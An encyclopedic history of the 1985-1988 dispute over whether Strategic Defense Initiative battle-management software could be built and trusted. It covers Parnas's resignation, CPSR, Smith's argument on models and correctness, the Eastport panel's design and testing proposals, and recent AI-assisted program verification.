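# The dispute over Star Wars software, 1985 to 1988: Parnas, Smith and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

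## The missile-defense program and the resignation that began the dispute

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research program for a defense against nuclear missiles. It began with a speech by President Ronald Reagan on 23 March 1983, in which he asked scientists for the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The press soon called it "Star Wars". From the summer of 1985, computer scientists argued in public about whether anyone could write the software to run such a defense, and whether anyone could have good reason to trust it before an attack.

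The dispute over Star Wars software became national news when David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience in Navy weapons programs, resigned from a Pentagon panel advising on it. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an association of computer scientists worried about nuclear war, publicly supported him. His former colleagues on the panel maintained that the software could work, and in 1988 a congressional agency assessed both positions.

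### What the defense had to do

A Soviet missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and the planners wanted to attack it throughout its flight. It is easiest to detect in the boost phase, while its engines burn, because infrared sensors in space can pick up the flame. It is also most worth hitting then, because all its warheads are still in one place. The Office of Technology Assessment (1985), the nonpartisan body that advised Congress on technical questions, put this phase at three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile. In that time the software would have to recognize the launch, work out where the missile was heading and choose a weapon to fire at it.

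After the engines stop, the front section of the missile releases its warheads one by one, along with decoys. They then coast through space for roughly twenty minutes in the midcourse phase, which is the longest and probably the hardest for the software. Without air resistance, a light balloon travels exactly as a heavy warhead does, so the programs must track every object and use subtler differences to distinguish them. In the terminal phase, the objects fall back into the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away the light decoys. The warheads are then much easier to identify, but only a minute or so remains.

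A Pentagon study team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, examined the idea in 1983. It reportedly assumed an attack of 2,000 missiles, each releasing between 10 and 100 objects or more. On that assumption, the later layers of the defense would have to sort 20,000 to 200,000 objects, or fewer if boost-phase weapons had already destroyed some of the missiles.

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) listed what the software would have to do. It would have to warn of an attack, determine the attack's source and likely targets, compute trajectories, tell warheads from decoys, assign each target to particular sensors and weapons, control those weapons in detail, and judge after every shot whether it had hit. The last task mattered because if a weapon missed in the boost phase, the next layer of defenses would have to be told about the miss and where to look.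 The Pentagon's term for this software was "battle management."

The Fletcher team devoted one volume of its report to battle management. In it, the team warned that specifying, writing, testing and maintaining the software would be harder than any software project yet completed, civil or military. The team still recommended going ahead with the research.

### How big, and how many errors

The Fletcher team estimated that the software would take about 10 million lines of code. *Star Wars*, a chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, opens with a passage from the magazine *Science* of April 1985 that gives a figure of up to 100 million lines of "error-free" code. Neither number came from a design, and the tenfold gap reflects how little anyone knew about the system. Design work had only begun, as Mohr (1985) reported that July in the *New York Times* article *Scientist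 Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, and most of the sensors and weapons that the software would control did not exist. A line count also depends heavily on whether it includes simulators and test tools or only the programs that fight the battle.

The word "error-free" shaped the dispute more than the number did. A software error, or bug, is a mistake in a program's instructions. The computer follows them exactly, but in some combination of circumstances they are not what the programmer intended, or the programmer never considered that combination. Unlike a worn or broken part, the mistake is there from the start, and it does no harm until the combination occurs. Parnas's example was a space shuttle flight that could not start because events in its computers had occurred in the wrong sequence, one that extensive testing had not revealed.

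A large program allows far more combinations than anyone can test. Parnas said that programmers therefore do not expect a program to be right the first time, and spend at least as long testing and correcting it as they spent writing it. They release it when new errors turn up slowly enough for management to accept, and users find many of the rest. In the Navy, this could mean flying programmers to ships by helicopter to change the software there. Herbert Lin, a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also said publicly in July 1985 that "no program works the first time". That December he argued in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in *Scientific American*, that reliable software for missile defense might be impossible.

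Fixing errors as they appear in use works well enough for most software, but a missile defense would not be used for real until the one battle it was built to fight.

### Parnas resigns

In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the program, convened a Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management and paid its members $1,000 a day. Mohr counted nine members; the Los Angeles Times, in *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, counted ten. Parnas understood the panel's task as identifying the computer science problems that would have to be solved before an effective defense could be deployed. But SDIO, in the memorandum it attached to the panel's eventual report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), described the task as devising a computing and communications "response" to the battle management problem and recommending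 research. Under that wording, the members' job was to find a solution, with little attention to whether one existed.

Parnas came to the dispute from work on military software, not from the peace movement. He was a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, an American citizen with secret clearances, and he had worked with the Naval Research Laboratory since the early 1970s. The Navy had asked him to show that the methods academics recommended would work on a real weapons program, so he had spent years rebuilding the flight software of the A-7 attack aircraft. He was still consulting for the Navy when he resigned.

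Parnas attended the panel's first meeting and then spent two weeks writing position papers, at first to organize his own thoughts. On 28 June he sent his resignation to Commander James Offutt, the SDIO official responsible for battle management, with eight short essays attached, 17 pages in all. In them he reviewed the available methods, from ordinary programming to artificial intelligence and mathematical proof, and concluded that none would produce software anyone could trust. The letter was partly about money. Finn and DuPont quote his remark that at the panel's first sittings "I could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone" in their history of CPSR, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020). At the time, SDIO hoped to spend $33 billion over six years on research and testing.

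The *New York Times* reported the resignation on 12 July and the *Los Angeles Times* two days later, describing it as the first known case of a scientist hired by the program quitting it. Offutt conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current techniques of writing programs would not be reliable. But he said that SDI was a research program, that Parnas and the others had been there to look for new techniques, and that computer simulation would allow realistic testing. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was "not convinced that it's either feasible or infeasible".

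Jon Jacky had already raised the software objection in an article in *The Atlantic* that June. Jacky (2023) writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that he believes it was the first article in a popular magazine to explain that computing would be a serious problem for SDI. Parnas added an insider's authority and a text that others could dispute. *American Scientist* published the eight essays in full that autumn, and *Communications of the ACM*, a journal that most American computer scientists received, reprinted them in December.

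### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

CPSR was older than SDI. It grew out of an internal mailing list at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, where Severo Ornstein and other researchers began discussing nuclear war in 1981. Ornstein had worked on SAGE, an early computerized air-defense system. People from Stanford and nearby companies joined, and the group chose its name in the summer of 1982. It registered as a non-profit organization in early 1983, within a few weeks of Reagan's speech. It modeled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who used their professional standing to oppose nuclear war.

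CPSR was founded out of concern that a computer failure, a human error or both together might accidentally start a nuclear war. Finn and DuPont describe an early disagreement over how to present this concern to the public. At some meetings, often led by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, members debated whether to call military computing wrong or only unworkable. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favored technical arguments about the limits of computers, and CPSR mostly followed him in its early years. In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published a criticism of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence program that made this kind of argument. They wrote that such systems may act inappropriately in unforeseen situations and so should not make decisions where a mistake would be devastating.

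SDI suited that approach very well. CPSR circulated Parnas's essays, sent a slide show around the country and trained speakers to explain why nobody could test the defense. Its guidelines as a non-profit barred it from lobbying for particular bills, and it presented the campaign as education. Parnas was an ally only on SDI, and Finn and DuPont note that he did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons work. By 1988–89 the organization had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members; it dissolved in 2013, according to Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019).

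### The MIT debate and the Senate hearing

In the autumn of 1985, CPSR sponsored a debate at MIT titled "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?" Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written *Computer Power and Human Reason*, spoke against. Seitz and Danny Cohen, the chairman of the panel, spoke in favor. Michael Dertouzos moderated. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer 2002) notes that part of the audience laughed when Dertouzos mentioned in his introduction that planners expected the system to keep "a consistent distributed database" of tracks. Such a database would require computers scattered through space to hold the same picture of the battle at the same moment, despite message delays and enemy attacks on the links.

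Parnas told the audience that "it is absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". He meant knowing with the confidence you have that your car will start when you turn the key. Weizenbaum mainly argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specification, the precise description of what it should do, cannot be known in advance. Seitz answered that everything depended on how the designers organized the system, and sketched a hierarchy of smaller parts. According to Bowyer's *Video Review* of the debate, Cohen suggested that the software's size might even become an asset. When Cohen cited the space shuttle as a large program that worked, Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch until the last second, but a president cannot telephone Moscow to delay a war.

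Both sides made concessions, but neither conceded the main point. Parnas said that his argument did not depend on the size of the software, which made the figures of 10 million and 100 million lines irrelevant to it. Seitz quoted the panel's own finding that feasibility was "very sensitive to the choice of system architecture", which implies that some designs would fail. Commander Offutt had already admitted that current methods were weak. Since July, Seitz had also gone from being undecided to arguing that the system was feasible.

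Bowyer, who built a university course around the recording, thinks Parnas had the better argument. In his deliberately oversimplified summary, Parnas says "We can't test it" and Seitz replies "We can build it." Bowyer also noticed that the two men started from different sentences of Reagan's speech. Parnas started from the one about making nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete, and Seitz from the one about a long-term program to *begin* to eliminate the threat. A defense that stops only some of the missiles might achieve the second aim but certainly not the first, so the two men disagreed partly about what the software was supposed to achieve.

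On 3 December 1985 Parnas and his critics appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Parnas testified that the country could never have confidence in the software, whether its design was centralized or decentralized, as the panel favored. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, objected that the program's critics were demanding perfection. He said the telephone network was more reliable than its individual parts and worked well despite occasional small failures. Parnas replied that the telephone system had been through years of heavy use and had no enemy trying to make it fail. Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Cohen expected no breakthroughs in software but thought programmers could build something to "do the job" anyway.

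### Technical, political and moral objections

The technical claim was only that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting this software before it was needed. Someone could accept this and still support SDI for other reasons, such as the defense Bowyer mentions, later made by Reagan's supporters, that the program put pressure on the Soviet Union whether or not it could work. It was also possible to oppose SDI because it would speed up the arms race, even while rejecting the technical claim.

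Parnas said in 1985 that his argument did not depend on politics, and told the Senate that he had no political objections to the program. But at MIT he also argued that SDI would leave the United States weaker. By 1987 his views had changed a good deal. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas 1987), he called the technology dangerous because it would lead to more nuclear weapons, and said he wanted no further contracts with the American military. He credited SDI with having "opened the eyes of even the voluntarily blind like myself". If his account is right, he reached his technical conclusion before his political one, which counts against the suspicion that he had disguised a political view as an engineering judgment.

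Parnas's moral argument concerned people who privately agreed with him and took the money anyway. He said that scientists who knew the defense Reagan had described "isn't real" repeatedly told him that the program was good for their laboratory or company. Old friends wrote to him that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. In a later essay, *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, he argued that a professional is responsible for his own actions and cannot hand his decisions to an outside authority. He must ask whether the task benefits society and make sure that he is solving the real problem, not just satisfying a supervisor for the moment. By this standard, someone who accepts funds to pursue a goal he believes is unattainable fails the public that pays, even if the research is good.

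That argument applies only to people who share the belief. A researcher who thought the question was open, as Seitz did in July 1985, could join the program to find out the answer and would not be deceiving anyone.

Other academics refused the money in advance. In late 1985 Clark Thompson, an assistant professor of computer science at Berkeley, circulated a pledge neither to apply for SDIO support nor to accept it. Its eight signers included Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, two leading theorists. In *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, they wrote both that a defense reliable enough to protect the population was not feasible in the foreseeable future and that a more limited one would only escalate the arms race. Similar petitions at several universities merged into one. By October 1986 its organizers reported nearly 7,000 signatures from faculty members and graduate students,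 including nearly 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 top-ranked physics departments. The signers were giving up money in fields where the Pentagon paid for much of the research. But the count is poor evidence about whether the programs could work, because physicists had no special knowledge of software, and someone who cared only about the arms race could sign as readily as someone who had read Parnas.

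## Why Parnas, Smith and CPSR held that the software could not be trusted

In the first of the eight essays he sent with his resignation, Parnas wrote mostly about software in general rather than missile defense. He asked why most engineering products work by the time they go on sale, while new software usually does not. He wrote that even the best programmers in the world had this trouble, because software lacks two properties that let other engineers trust their designs.

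### Continuity and repetition

A bridge or an amplifier is a continuous system, which means that a small change in input produces only a small change in output. Such a system has, in Parnas's phrase, "no hidden surprises" as long as every part stays within its normal range, so an engineer can test it at a few points and use mathematics to predict the rest of its behavior. If a beam holds ten tons and also holds twelve, she can be confident that it will hold eleven.

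The circuits in computer hardware jump from one state to another instead of changing continuously, and a whole computer has far too many states for anyone to test. But designers build the hardware largely from small circuits repeated thousands of times. They can test each kind of small circuit in all its states, so design errors in hardware are rare.

Software is neither continuous nor repetitive. A program that stores only 100 yes-or-no values has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Programmers also cannot infer much about how a program will behave in one state from its success in two similar ones, since changing a single value can send it down a different path. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

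Parnas saw two ways to reduce the problem. Programmers can divide a program into small modules, each simple enough to analyze completely, but surprises still arise when the modules interact. They can also describe the program in formal logic, which does not require continuity, but for real programs the resulting formulas were often harder to understand than the programs themselves.

### Six characteristics of the battle software

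All large programs have this weakness, and people rely on large programs every day. Parnas therefore used his second essay to list six characteristics of the battle management software, and drew a consequence from each:

1. Nobody could know before the battle how the targets and decoys would behave. Programmers have to make assumptions about the enemy's weapons when they decide how to recognize a target, how often to sample a sensor and how to filter out noise. If the enemy changed something on the day, the software could contain subtle but fatal errors.
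2. Nobody could predict which computers, sensors and communication links would survive an attack. Parnas knew of software that kept working through partial failures only where past experience showed which failures to expect, where they were rare and independent of one another, where the system had spare capacity, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. The missile defense met none of these conditions.
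3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to the software of a military aircraft goes through ground tests and then flight tests that come close to battle, and bugs still turn up in combat.
4. There would be no time for repairs. Parnas had heard of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, and he thought software became reliable only through such corrections in the field. He expected this war to last 30 to 90 minutes.
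5. The software would have to meet absolute deadlines without a known worst case. Programmers usually guarantee deadlines by working out a schedule in advance for the heaviest possible load. Here the load would depend on the attack, and the computing power available would depend on what had survived it.
6. The software would have to join together many sensors and weapons, most of them with large programs of their own, which different teams would go on changing for years. Every such change can upset the other parts.

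The first, second and fifth of these come from the enemy, so better programming alone would not remove them. The last depends more on the design, and the panel later proposed easing it by having the parts of the defense coordinate less closely.

Parnas concluded that the software could not be trusted. He thought fatal errors likely, but these arguments do not prove that it would fail. He told The New York Times (1985) that the worst of it was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, tied this to Reagan's purpose. The United States could give up deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation, only if it trusted the defense. If nobody could trust the software, the country would still rely on its own missiles, even if the software would in fact have worked.

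### Why he expected no rescue from better methods

SDIO answered that research would produce new techniques. Parnas had devoted five of his essays to the techniques people might have in mind.

Parnas began with the way most programmers worked. They wrote down what the machine must do first, then what it must do next, a method one teacher had summed up for him as "Think like a computer." This works for small problems. Once the next step depends on earlier events, the programmer has to remember every route by which the program could have reached that point, and eventually forgets one. With several computers running at once, there is no single sequence of steps to think through.

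Parnas believed in the better methods of his own field, software engineering. But he concluded from his work on the A-7's flight software that they reduce errors without removing the need to test a program in the field and correct it in use. Unlike an SDI team, his team had a working program, already flying on the aircraft, from which it could find out what the new one had to do.

Parnas was harsher about artificial intelligence, a term that in 1985 often meant rule-based programs. To build one, researchers asked human experts for their rules of thumb, wrote those rules into a program, and added another rule whenever the program met a case it could not handle. Parnas objected that experts' rules are incomplete and inconsistent, and that programs grown by trial and error behave in ways that are hard to predict. There were also no experts with experience of a nuclear missile war for researchers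 to ask.

"Automatic programming" meant having a computer write the program from a description of the task. Parnas regarded the term as a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than those then in use. It still required a precise description of the task, and nobody had the information to write one for SDI. He made the same objection to program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Researchers had verified small programs whose purpose was easy to state, but no one could write a trustworthy specification of the battle software.

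### Smith on models and the world

Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, built his whole case on that last difficulty. He wrote his paper, *The Limits of Correctness*, for a symposium in Budapest on unintentional nuclear war. The symposium opened on 28 June 1985, the day Parnas sent his resignation, so neither man was answering the other. Smith (1985) argued that no one could sleep more easily even if mathematicians had proved all the programs in nuclear weapons systems correct.

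Smith's main example came from press reports of a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles flying toward the United States. Officials conferred hurriedly and doubted the warning because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. An attempt to override the warning failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea cable.

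Smith explained the mistake using what he called a model, the simplified picture of the world that designers form before they write a program. A traffic light that detects cars by their metal depends on a model of traffic, and cyclists have trouble with it because a bicycle contains too little metal. Designers have to leave things out, because a complete model would be as complicated as the world and therefore useless. But a computer that controls radars and missiles acts on the world itself, including everything its designers left out of the model.

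Proving a program correct requires two documents, both written in the terms of the model. The specification describes what the program should achieve, for example "make one milk delivery at each store, driving the shortest possible distance". The program lists the steps, such as driving four blocks north, turning right and stopping at the grocery. A proof of correctness establishes that anything that follows the steps will satisfy the specification.

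Smith used a program for factoring numbers to show how little it can mean to prove that a program meets its specification. Given a number C, the program must produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until one works, and proves that it always meets the specification. He then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. For any other number C, it returns 1 and C. The proof is correct, because 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to specify that he did not want 1 as a factor. If he adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, a new version of the program could return −1 and −14, which also meets the new specification.

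A proof shows that two descriptions agree, but it does not compare the model with the world. If someone had specified the Thule system formally and proved its program correct, the moon would still have been missing from both the specification and the program. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He still thought proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces people to state their assumptions and often reveals mistakes.

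Simulation has the same limit, because the simulated attack also comes from a model. A designer who has not thought of the moon will not put it into the simulator. Smith observed that people trust programs mainly because they have worked for a long time in their actual setting, with room for failures along the way. A missile defense would "never, God willing," have such a trial.

Smith compared this with how people treat one another. An army expects a soldier to be reliable rather than correct, and it can court-martial him for obeying an order to murder civilians, because everybody knows that instructions fail to foresee some situations. Smith did not conclude that a person should take over from the computer, because a person with only seconds to decide would also be reasoning from a partial picture. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. He also said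 that nobody knew what human responsibility consisted of, and that artificial intelligence was about as close to building it into machines "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon".

People in the loop can also make mistakes. On another occasion an operator mounted a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack on a backup computer, which then happened to take over from the main one, and the staff briefly took the simulation for a real attack. Borning (1987) counted several occasions on which the North American warning center had mistakenly reported Soviet missiles. People recognized the error in time in each case, which supports Smith's preference for slower systems. A defense that had to fire within the three to five minutes of the boost phase would leave people very little time to catch such errors.

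Progress could weaken several of Parnas's objections, which describe the state of the art in 1985: the difficulty of formal logic, the small size of verified programs, and the poor training of programmers. Smith's argument would hold even with perfect proofs of programs of any size. But it applies to every computer system, including the many that people trust with good reason, so by itself it does not show why SDI in particular could not be trusted. To show that, Smith needed the same fact as Parnas, that nobody could try the system in real use before depending on it.

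### The quarrel over program verification

Criticism of program verification predated SDI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining its proof to one another, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. They thought program verifications were too long and dull for anyone to treat this way, so people could only take them on faith. Lipton later joined the SDIO panel, so doubts about verification did not commit a person to Parnas's side.

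In *Program Verification* (September 1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. He distinguished the algorithm, a logical structure that one can prove theorems about, from the program, which causes physical events in a machine. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten researchers answered Fetzer angrily the following March in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They wrote that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee, and that technical papers in the field had carefully stated its limits. They wanted trustworthy systems, whose developers would be willing to take public responsibility for the consequences, and they admitted that nobody had yet achieved this. Fetzer replied that he had found the promise of certainty in the writings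 of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two of the field's most famous figures. Both sides accepted that a proof cannot guarantee how a machine will behave. Their agreement does not answer Smith's objection, which was about the specification. He had never accused verifiers of promising certainty about hardware.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied aircraft accidents, replied to Smith more carefully in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He denied that every specification depends on a simplified model of the world. The statement that a jacket is red, he argued, is no less true for leaving out the jacket's size. He added that people who knew the world only through models could never tell whether a model resembled it. If they can tell, they must have some direct knowledge of the world, which they can sometimes put straight into the specification. The clearest case is a program that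 does pure mathematics.

This refutes Smith's claim in its most general form, but it does not help the case for SDI. Ladkin listed the missile early-warning system among the cases where nobody can establish precisely that the requirements match what people want, and he called requirements "the logical weak point".

### The limits of 1985 in 2026

Verification can now handle programs much longer than the several hundred lines that Smith gave as its limit. According to Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the verified kernel seL4 (a kernel is the core program of an operating system) has 8,700 lines of code, and its main proofs run to about 165,000 lines. When the developers added one feature, redoing the verification took about a person-year. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says that verified software is still the exception because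 of this manual work.

AI has now taken over much of that work. Donaldson dates the change to the most advanced language models of late 2025, which he found markedly better at formal proof. In 2026 the MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. They report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that this took 102 days, including developing the method. The proof has about 1.6 million lines and exposed 11 bugs in the kernel. It deals with interrupts, power failures and several processors running at once, which are close to the complications that Parnas thought made programs impossible to follow.

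Nobody has to read those 1.6 million lines, because a conventional program, the proof checker, confirms every step. De Millo and colleagues' objection is therefore much weaker, since people need to trust only the checker, the assumptions and the statement of the theorem.

Size is still an obstacle. The Fletcher team's estimate of 10 million lines is about 1,500 times the length of xv6, and Donaldson cites a study suggesting that proofs grow with the square of the size of the statement they prove. Agents may overcome this too, and it would be unwise to rest a case against SDI on a size limit that has moved so fast since late 2025.

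Automatic programming has also gone further than Parnas expected. In *OSFoundry* (2026), AI agents produced a complete operating system from written specifications. The system started up and passed its tests, and the agents later added a graphical interface from new specifications. The developers did not prove the system correct. The project fits Parnas's description of automatic programming quite well, since people still had to state what they wanted, in a much higher-level language.

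Stating what the software should do is still the hard part. Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, and advises people to review and test specifications more carefully now that AI writes the proofs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) adds that many developers accept AI-written code with little or no review, so nobody may notice where plausible code departs from what they meant. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, has since come close to Smith's position. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" and that formal verification shows only that two formal models are consistent.

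Even the xv6 proof has a gap like the one in Smith's factoring program. One of its theorems is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a list of error messages. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this and point out that anyone can run xv6 and see it respond. They also found and corrected a mistake in the official formal model of the processor, but their theorem still depends on the rest of the model matching real machines. Engineers can check that by running the kernel on real hardware as often as they like. The specification for a missile defense would have to describe Soviet decoys that no American had seen, and only an attack could show whether it was right.

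## Why the Eastport panel and its allies held that it could be built

Parnas's former colleagues on the panel met for 17 days in the summer of 1985. In December, as the Eastport Study Group, they reported that engineers could develop the technology for the battle management software within several years. Danny Cohen chaired the group, which included Richard Lipton of Princeton and a retired Air Force general. Charles Seitz combined the members' chapters into one report.

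The Eastport Study Group agreed with Parnas on many points. It wrote that software of this size would inevitably contain errors, and it expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write 10 million lines without them. It did not think that automatic programming, artificial intelligence or program verification would be enough. It wrote that software technology was developing "against inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability. But it thought the defense itself could be designed to make the programmers' job easier.

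The military contractors had produced ten preliminary designs for SDIO, and the panel did not regard the ones it reviewed as feasible. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and left the software for later, treating it as an extra that would cost less than 5 percent of the total. The panel understood that, because weapons are expensive, designers would be tempted to save a few by writing cleverer software. It preferred to waste some shots and use computing power freely on simple methods, because the alternative might be a cheaper defense that "simply does not work".

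### A hierarchy of battle groups

The contractors had followed a model in the Fletcher study, in which every part of the defense could use a single file of all the objects in flight. The panel thought a missile defense could work without such a file. A bank has to record every transaction, because losing even a small one makes its accounts wrong, but a satellite that loses its list of targets can rebuild it from the next sensor readings.

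The panel proposed a hierarchy like a military chain of command. At the bottom, each sensor or weapon would have its own fairly conventional software. A sensor might receive an order to search an area and reply with measurements. Above these would be battle groups of a few nearby satellites, whose membership would change as the satellites moved along their orbits. Each group would combine its sensors' measurements, choose targets, fire, and send a summary to the next level up.

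In the panel's example, a group of satellites a few hundred kilometers above a launch site might update its missile positions every ten milliseconds or so, while the top of the hierarchy received a condensed picture about once a second. The slower rate is enough because missiles move very slowly compared with radio signals. A satellite also has no immediate use for information about events far beyond the range of its weapons.

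Some coordination would remain. Commanders would still have to authorize firing, and they could arm some groups and not others. Sensors in the same area would have to share measurements closely. In the midcourse phase, the software would also estimate where the warheads were going to land, so that no single area faced too many of them at the end. The panel thought this last kind of coordination was worth keeping but admitted that it would be hard to test directly, which is a significant exception in such a long and difficult phase.

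The panel also wanted programs that could limit the damage from their own errors. One idea was to attach units to every number, so the computer would catch an attempt to add meters to grams. Another was to attach a margin of error. A report of 600 launches, plus or minus 4, could justify activating the defense, while 600 plus or minus 400 would suggest the sensor readings conflicted.

This simpler design wastes some shots, because satellites that choose their targets separately will sometimes fire at the same missile. The panel estimated from a preliminary analysis and some simulations that uncoordinated satellites would need only about 20 percent more shots in the boost phase than perfectly coordinated ones. This figure is very important to the panel's case because it suggests that the waste would be small. But according to a footnote in the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988),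 nobody had made the analysis or its assumptions available. The agency also warned that groups unable to share their lists of targets might each have to follow more objects and sort warheads from decoys themselves, which could make their programs more complicated.

Later supporters relied on the figure too heavily. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) took it to mean that a defense with no coordination at all would need only 20 percent more weapons. But the panel had counted shots in the boost phase and had never proposed removing all coordination.

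### Testing a defense in parts

The panel wanted simulation to begin before anyone had chosen a design. Several teams would each spend about 25 person-years on a prototype and run it through simulated battles, while "red teams" invented new attacks and testers deliberately broke parts of the system. After deployment, engineers would keep testing the system by feeding simulated data to a battle group in orbit and simulating the effects of its weapons, which the panel called in-line testing.

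The panel expected all this to replace ordinary testing "largely (but not completely)". It wanted several simulators, built separately, so that comparing their results would expose mistakes. But it also wanted them to use the same models, so that the same input would give similar results. The comparison could therefore catch a programming error in one simulator but not a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys that they all shared, so it did not answer Smith's objection to simulation.

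The panel had a better answer to the complaint that nobody could test the whole defense. It pointed out that nobody had ever tested the whole American nuclear strike force either, yet people trusted it. They could do so, the panel argued, because bombers, submarines and land-based missiles differ enough that one Soviet countermeasure would not stop them all, and because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. If a type of missile has been on target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can assume that about the same proportion will hit in a real attack. If a defense were made of independent battle groups, planners could likewise test each group and infer that the whole would work.

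Another calculation, which is an illustration and not the panel's own, shows how much depends on whether the missiles fail independently. Suppose each missile has an 80 percent chance of hitting and the country fires 1,000. If they fail independently, the average number of hits is 1,000 × 0.8 = 800. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13. The number of hits will be between about 775 and 825 nineteen times out of twenty.

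Now suppose that all 1,000 missiles share a flaw, and that there is a 10 percent chance the circumstances of the attack will trigger it and disable them all. Otherwise each missile has an 88.9 percent chance of hitting. The average number of hits is still 0.9 × 889 = 800, but the standard deviation is now about 267, and there is a 10 percent chance of no hits. If only a real attack can trigger the flaw, peacetime tests will never reveal it.

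Even without such a flaw, a missile that hits in 16 of 20 tests could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent, and the error in the estimate would apply to the whole force.

Whether battle groups could fail independently depends on what makes them fail. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a copy of a program fails exactly as the original does under the same conditions. If the conditions vary from one satellite to another, as when radiation from a nearby explosion wipes one computer's memory, the copies may well fail separately. But a new type of decoy could confuse every battle group that met it. The strike force also contains many copies of the same missile, but a missile's test flight is much like its flight in a war, while the test of a defensive weapon depends on a guess about what the enemy will do.

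The panel's remedy was to have different companies write the software for different parts of the defense. It did not know whether programmers working separately would tend to make the same mistakes, so it recommended research, and it acknowledged that strongly correlated errors would count against running several versions of a program side by side. Separate teams protect well against programming slips but poorly against shared ignorance, and even programmers who made quite different mistakes would be working from the same intelligence about Soviet weapons.

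By 1989 the Heritage Foundation was pointing to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptor satellites that would each carry a computer and need little central guidance. The plan took the panel's idea nearly as far as it could go. It would greatly reduce the chance of a failure spreading between satellites, but if they all ran the same program, one mistake in it could still disable thousands of them.

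### Brooks, Buchsbaum and McCarthy

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system and written a famous book about its troubles, supported the panel's view. He told a Senate subcommittee that he saw "no reason why we could not build" such software with existing methods. He was not optimistic about software in general, and argued in an essay quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment that no invention would improve software as electronics had improved hardware. His testimony carries weight because he knew how large projects go wrong, but it addressed whether people could build the software, whereas Parnas's central claim was that they could not know whether to trust it.

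Solomon Buchsbaum testified that comparable systems on the ground had already demonstrated most, if not all, of the essential features of battle management. He considered the telephone network the most relevant of these systems.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence research, made the same comparison more aggressively. In a letter dated 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. The letter ends with his name and appeals to his 30 years of research, so he almost certainly wrote it. The surviving copy leaves the recipient's name blank. His earlier drafts, kept in a single file (McCarthy, 1985, *Computing for SDI*), include the addresses of a senator and a congressman, and a suggestion from someone named Jastrow.

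McCarthy's main evidence was AT&T's electronic switching program. According to the letter, it had 50 million lines, far more than the 10 million instructions the Fletcher study estimated for SDI, and had worked well "from the moment it was put into operation". His figures were not very firm, since in a draft from a few days earlier he had described the same program as about the length of the Fletcher estimate.

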